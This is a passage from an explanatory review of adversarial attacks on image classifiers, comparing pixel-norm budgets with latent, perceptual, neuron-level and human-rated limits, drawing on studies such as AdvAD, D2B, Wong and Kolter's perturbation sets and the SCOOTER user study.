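For example, a process with two steps might have r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 2, so the weights are 0.5 and 1.5. For a budget of 0.03, the attack clips each change to the noise at 0.015. The largest possible change to a pixel is 0.5 × 0.015 + 1.5 × 0.015 = 0.03.

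This works because every step is linear in the image and the noise, with weights that the attacker knows in advance. A change made at one step reaches the final image with a fixed weight, regardless of the other steps. The classifier's gradient depends on the current image, but the clipping limits its effect. In an ordinary diffusion model, the changes would not add up with known weights, because changing the image at one step would also change the noise that the network estimates at every later step, by amounts that depend on the network's Lipschitz constant.

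Li, He and colleagues also considered enforcing the budget by clipping the intermediate image at every step, but rejected this because it disrupts the path from noise to image and weakens the attack's guidance.

They tested AdvAD on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The table shows the results for ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success | Largest pixel change | L2 change | Time in seconds |
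|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.6% | 0.031 | 8.17 | 25 |
| AdvAD, 1,000 steps | 99.7% | 0.010 | 1.06 | 2,201 |
| DiffAttack | 96.6% | 0.743 | 30.51 | 34,954 |

AdvAD used only about a third of its budget because its changes to the noise shrink as the classifier loses confidence in the right answer. DiffAttack has no pixel budget and changed some values by about 190 levels.

The attack transferred poorly when it changed the images only slightly. Images made with 1,000 steps fooled MobileNet-V2, a classifier the attack had not used, 18.3% of the time. With ten steps, the rate rose to 44.3%, but the L2 change also rose to 7.21. The pixel limit of 8/255 holds for any number of steps.

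AdvAD is a pixel attack in the form of a diffusion process, and its images need not be ones that a decoder could produce. If an attacker ran the same process on latent codes, the derivation would limit the change to each latent value, but the decoder could still amplify that change by an unknown amount.

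## Should the change be limited by another measure?

The methods so far keep the pixel budget and are designed to make a decoder attack meet it. Some researchers would rather replace the budget, because they argue that pixel norms are a poor measure of what people see and that a decoder can make large pixel changes look natural.

### What a pixel norm misses

Researchers limit the pixel change so that the altered image still looks like the original, but the norm is only a proxy for visual similarity. Raising every value in a photograph by 20 levels looks like a slightly longer exposure. Moving each value up or down by 16 levels at random looks like grain and is easy to see in a clear sky. Yet the brightening is the larger change in both L-infinity and L2. For a 224 by 224 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, the L2 length is about 30 for the brightening and 24 for the grain.

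*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) found a similar mismatch in tests with 252 people. Its attack, D2B, limits how far a network's internal values move but does not limit pixel changes. Participants saw each pair of original and attacked images for five seconds and said which one looked unreal. When the attack targeted a classifier trained to resist pixel attacks, people mistook D2B's image for the real one in about 36% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. The result was similar for a pixel attack limited to about 5 levels, although D2B's largest pixel change averaged about 56 levels. D2B fooled the classifier on 97% of images, compared with 37% for the pixel attack.

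### What a pixel norm provides

Anyone with the original and attacked images can compute a pixel norm and get the same answer, without needing a particular neural network or a panel of people. An image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so an attack that succeeds at a small budget also counts as a success at every larger one.

The norm also matches the guarantees that some defences offer. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated ball alters the classifier's answer. One common method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. If the classifier chooses that class for a share p of noisy copies, no change with an L2 length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p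 = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. (In practice p is a cautious estimate from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability.)

On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this certificate also covers every L-infinity change of up to 0.64/√3072, or about 2.9 levels on the 0–255 scale. It does not cover the whole 8/255 ball, which contains changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74. A decoder attack that changes the image by 5 in L2 is even further outside the certified radius, so the proof does not rule out its success.

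### A ball in latent space

A limit on the change to the latent code is the easiest replacement to enforce, but what it allows depends on the decoder. Rescaling the codes changes how much the image can change within a given radius, and retraining the decoder changes which images can be produced within that radius.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, set out when a latent ball is a meaningful limit. They start from pairs of images, such as a photograph and a foggy version of it, and train a generator g(z, x) that takes the original x as well as a code z. The allowed images are

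S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

They ask for two properties. The "necessary subset" property requires S(x) to contain an image within a small distance of the real altered image. The set of all possible images would meet this requirement perfectly, so this property alone does not guarantee a useful limit. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires the real altered image to have a high probability when z is drawn at random from the ball. This penalizes a generator that spreads its probability over unrelated images.

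Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder has both properties if it is trained well enough. During training, its encoder takes both images in a pair and outputs a normal distribution over codes. A second network, the prior, takes only the original image and outputs another. Training reduces both the squared error of the generated image and the divergence between the two distributions.

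The first proof is mainly an argument about averages. Suppose codes from a normal distribution give an average squared error of s, and a ball contains half of the distribution. If every code in the ball had a squared error above 2s, that half alone would push the average above s. So at least one code in the ball has a squared error of 2s or less. For a ball that contains a share 1 − α of the distribution, the bound is s/(1 − α). The theorem then enlarges the ball to allow for the divergence between the encoder and the prior.

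The first theorem guarantees one good code but does not cover the others. A second theorem bounds the average error over the ball, with a factor that depends exponentially on the radius and the divergence. Attackers search for small regions of codes whose images show a different class, and neither theorem rules these out.

To test the approach, Wong and Kolter trained a generator on 12 kinds of image corruption, such as fog and blur, applied to CIFAR-10. They chose radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the codes of corrupted images. They then attacked several classifiers within those balls:

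| How the classifier was trained | Accuracy, clean images | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Against L2 pixel attacks | 90.8% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Against L-infinity pixel attacks | 89.7% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Against attacks in the learned set | 94.6% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training against pixel attacks helped considerably at the smaller radii but much less at a radius of 10.2. The last classifier had an advantage because the same generator produced both its training attacks and the test attacks.

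The closest images in the ball differed from the real corrupted images by an average error of 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixels between 0 and 1, the typical difference is about 18 levels on the 0–255 scale, so the set contains only approximations of the real corruptions. Wong and Kolter need a distance between images to check their generator, and their example is a pixel distance.

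The method suits changes that nobody can express as a formula. In another experiment, the generator learned from photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. Moving a lamp can change many pixels by far more than 8 levels without changing what the scene contains.

Wong and Kolter also apply randomized smoothing to the latent code. The resulting certificate covers a ball of codes, so it applies only to the images that this generator makes from those codes. Changing an image's pixels directly by one intensity level will usually produce an image outside that set.

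### Distances computed by a network

LPIPS measures how much two images differ in the internal features of a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use it as a budget and report that this closely approximates the set of changes that people cannot see. If φ(x) is the list of suitably scaled features for image x, a budget of this kind requires

‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

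The ball is simple in feature space, but the attacker has to find an image whose features lie in it. Even a pixel attack therefore has to enforce the limit through a non-linear network, and a decoder attack has to enforce it through two, because the limit applies to φ(D(z)). The remedies are the same as for a pixel budget: penalties, bisection, Jacobians and constrained solvers such as PWCF.

An attack may be more likely to have an allowed code to start from if the budget limits LPIPS instead of L-infinity distance. Developers often train image autoencoders to reduce a perceptual loss similar to LPIPS, so encoding and decoding the unmodified image may use up a smaller share of an LPIPS budget than of an L-infinity budget.

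Zheng objects that learned measures can themselves be attacked. Zheng's example is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which takes its features from a classifier called Inception. An attack that targets Inception distorts those features, so the score no longer reflects what people see. Zheng extends the objection to LPIPS, arguing that learned measures compare distributions and adversarial examples lie outside the normal distribution by design.

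The Inception example is convincing, but the case for extending it to LPIPS is weaker, because LPIPS compares two individual images, not two distributions. An attack that maximises a classifier's loss within an LPIPS budget will tend to produce images with a large visible change but a small change in the features LPIPS compares. A pixel norm can also underestimate visible changes, but its formula is simple enough that we can predict which ones.

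### Limits on internal neurons

Xu, Tao and Zhang also place their limit inside a network, but they limit each neuron separately. A fixed limit does not work well, because the same numerical change can matter a lot for one neuron and little for another. How much it matters can also depend on the neuron's current value.

Xu, Tao and Zhang record each neuron's values over the training images and limit how many percentile points the value may move. For example, suppose a neuron's values follow a standard normal distribution and the limit is 10 points. If the original image puts the neuron at 0, the 50th percentile, it may move between −0.25 and 0.25. If it starts at 2, near the 98th percentile, it may fall to 1.16 but has no upper limit, because a normal distribution has no largest value. With recorded data, the upper limit would be the largest value in the training set. They argue that the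 network is probably insensitive to changes among such extreme values.

Where the limit is placed also matters. Many layers replace negative values with zero, so a limit placed after that step does not restrict changes to values that stay negative. A limit on only one of two parallel branches leaves the other unrestricted, which produced unnatural images. Xu, Tao and Zhang therefore place the limit at a point that all information must pass through and where the values are roughly normally distributed.

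They enforce the limit with a penalty on each neuron,

k·(change ÷ allowed change)ᵇ

where k and b are constants. The penalty equals k at the limit and keeps growing beyond it, so it is soft. They preferred it to clipping the neurons, which stops the gradient. The table shows average results for a ResNet-152 trained to resist pixel attacks. BIM is PGD without a random start, here limited to about 10 levels.

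| Attack | Success | L-infinity pixel change | L2 pixel change | Largest neuron shift, in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 58% | 0.04 | 14.49 | 65 |
| D2B, limit of 6.5 points | 61% | 0.11 | 6.65 | 6 |
| D2B, limit of 26 points | 97% | 0.22 | 21.84 | 26 |

The first two attacks have nearly the same success rate, but which one made the smaller change depends on the measure. BIM's change is smaller in L-infinity, while D2B's is less than half as large in L2 and much smaller inside the network.

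D2B's average shifts are close to their limits, so this penalty worked much better than that of Shaar and colleagues, although individual images may have exceeded their limits. Xu, Tao and Zhang also rely on the hypothesis that small changes inside the network mean small changes in what the image shows. The limit depends on the network and training data used to calculate the percentiles. D2B adjusts pixels directly, but a decoder attack would again have to translate the limit into one on the decoder's input.

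### A score instead of a limit

Zheng proposes the Similarity-Delta Measure (SDM), which combines an attack's success with the structural similarity (SSIM) of its images. Let Acc₀ and S₀ be the classifier's accuracy and the average SSIM after a plain round trip through the autoencoder, and let Acc and S be the same quantities after the attack. Then

ΔAcc = (Acc₀ − Acc)/Acc₀

ΔS = (S₀ − S)/S₀

SDM = −ln(1 − (1 − γ)·ΔAcc)/(ΔS + c)

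where γ and c are tiny constants that prevent a logarithm of zero and a division by zero. The published formula lacks the minus sign, which would make the scores negative although Zheng reports positive ones. Zheng also gives γ as both 0.001 and 0.999, but only 0.001 is consistent with scores of this size.

The formula assumes that each further success requires a larger loss of similarity as an attack gets closer to fooling the classifier on every image. As an equation, this is d(ΔAcc)/d(ΔS) = K·(1 − ΔAcc). Solving it gives K = −ln(1 − ΔAcc)/ΔS, which is the SDM score. A higher score means more success for the same loss of similarity.

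Zheng's latent attacks scored between 150 and 225, while PGD scored between 15 and 22, but these scores use different baselines. Zheng sets S₀ to 1 for pixel attacks. For latent attacks, S₀ is the similarity after the image is encoded and decoded, so the reconstruction error doesn't count against them.

This difference may account for much of the gap. On a vision transformer, both attacks reduced accuracy to 0.3% or less. If the round trip leaves the classifier's accuracy roughly unchanged, PGD's score of 21.7 corresponds to an SSIM of about 0.76. The latent attack's score of 225.3 corresponds to an SSIM about 2.5% below the round-trip value. If the round trip had an SSIM of 0.78, the latent images would also have an SSIM of about 0.76. They would be no more similar to the originals than PGD's images, but would score ten times higher. Zheng acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, but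 attributes this to pixel attacks not being designed to preserve similarity.

Zheng finds the score stable when ΔAcc is between 0.6 and 0.995, and the transformer result is probably just above that range. SDM also sets no limit. It ranks whole attacks and cannot be used to judge whether a particular image is acceptable.

### Asking people

If the aim is to make changes that people do not notice, the most direct test is to ask them. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, did this for six attacks with no pixel limit. They count attacks with only a latent limit as unrestricted too, because the pixels remain free. The three colour-based attacks were:

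- SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of an image.
- cAdv recolours parts of the image with a colourisation network.
- Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region with colours that are realistic for it.

The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack optimises a latent code and uses the model's attention maps to preserve the image's structure. AdvPP samples images that are both likely to fool the classifier and close in meaning to the original. ACA searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion within a latent budget of 0.1.

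Each attack tried to fool a ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed no obvious signs of editing. People rated only the attacked images that succeeded. The study worked as follows:

1. Volunteers recruited online took a colour-blindness test and had to identify the edited image in at least five of six pairs.
2. Each remaining participant rated 50 original photographs and 50 images from one attack, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).
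3. Six further images checked that participants were paying attention.

Of 599 people invited, 346 provided usable ratings: 74 for SemanticAdv, 61 each for cAdv and NCF, and 50 for each diffusion attack. Fazlija and colleagues report mean ratings rather than how often people noticed a change, but the means imply a minimum for how often they did. The lowest rating is −2, so if a share q of ratings is negative, the mean cannot be below −2q. A mean of −1.4 therefore requires at least 70% negative ratings. The last column gives this minimum.

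| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, originals | Rated as modified, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 53% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 83% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 84% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 69% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 25% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 57% |

Participants sometimes also suspected originals. A mean of 1.00 is possible even if a third of the originals received negative ratings, so the last column does not measure how well people could tell originals from adversarial images. The gap between the two means is better evidence. It ranges from 1.1 points for AdvPP to 2.7 for NCF.

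Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference does not prove that two sets of images look alike. An attack passed only if its ratings ruled out a difference of more than 0.2 points from the originals in either direction. They chose 0.2 because the mean rating of the originals varied by about that much between random groups of 50 participants. All six attacks failed. A seventh attack, which they had no part in designing, also failed. It is a transfer attack that stops at the smallest change expected to work. It fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of the photographs, but its ratings still differed from those of the originals by about one point.

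On this evidence, the attacks were not imperceptible, although the paper introducing DiffAttack uses that word in its title. But the test was demanding, because participants knew that some images were modified and were looking for signs of it. The classifier had also been trained to resist small changes, and it recognised the original photographs with high confidence, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than usual. The study included no attack with a pixel budget, so it does not show that PGD at 8/255 would have done better.

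Human ratings could limit the change. Fazlija and colleagues define imperceptibility as a bound on the difference between mean ratings. The bound applies to an attack's images on average, so images that look especially real could offset a few obvious fakes. Collecting the ratings also costs about £215 per attack, and an attacker cannot compute the gradient of a human rating.

#### Do automatic measures agree with people?

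Fazlija and colleagues compared human ratings of individual images with 15 automatic measures, including LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR. TOPIQ, a learned score of image quality, agreed best with the ratings overall. Its rank correlation with them was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, because NCF, DiffAttack and ACA images received only about two ratings each on average. But AdvPP images received about ten, and the best correlation for that attack was still only 0.10. The participants also judged each image without seeing the original, so an image could look genuine to them and still differ greatly from the original, which is the difference that LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR measure.

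Ranking by a distance between whole sets of images gave almost the reverse of the human ranking, with NCF best and AdvPP worst. However, this kind of distance tends to be larger for small sets, and the sets ranged from about 240 images for AdvPP to about 2,700 for NCF, so the ranking may partly reflect set size.

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text. It rated 95% of NCF's images negatively, but only 29% of AdvPP's. The researchers suggest using GPT-4o as a cheap first check before a study with people.

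### Two attacks with the same success rate

Suppose a classifier correctly recognises 1,000 photographs, and two attacks each fool it on 600 of them. Attack A is PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Attack B changes a latent code and has no pixel limit.

Attack A shows that the classifier resists 8/255 attacks on at most 400 of these photographs. If its developer claimed that it resists them on 50% of the same set, the claim was wrong. The limit of 400 also applies to every larger budget, because a larger budget allows every change that 8/255 allows. If the developer had a certificate at 8/255 for any of the 600 photographs on which the attack succeeded, the proof, the code or the measurement must contain a mistake. The other 400 are not necessarily safe, since PGD may have missed a successful change.

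Attack B shows that the decoder can produce 600 images that the classifier gets wrong, but by itself it contradicts neither the claim nor the certificates. Measuring the pixel changes afterwards gives more information:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs on which it succeeds | 600 | 600 |
| Successes within 8/255 | 600 | 90 |
| Largest change among the rest | none left | 150 levels |
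| Most photographs that can be safe at 8/255 | 400 | 910 |

Attack B limits the number of safe photographs to 400, but only for budgets of 150 levels or more. No classifier could withstand a budget that large, so this result does not count against the classifier.

Someone also has to check that B's images still show the same objects. If people see a different object in 60 of the 600, the classifier may have been right about those, and only 540 clear errors remain. SCOOTER's ratings do not provide this check, because participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's images as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals.

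Attacks with equal success rates can still differ in strength. B could change the pixels much more than A could, yet it fooled the classifier no more often. B's search may have been worse, or its decoder may have been unable to produce some of the images A found.

Attack B may still matter more to someone who uses the classifier, because real attackers have no reason to stop at 8/255. NCF fooled a classifier trained against small pixel changes on 92.2% of photographs, although people easily saw that its images were modified. An attacker can use such images where a classifier screens uploads and nobody looks at them.
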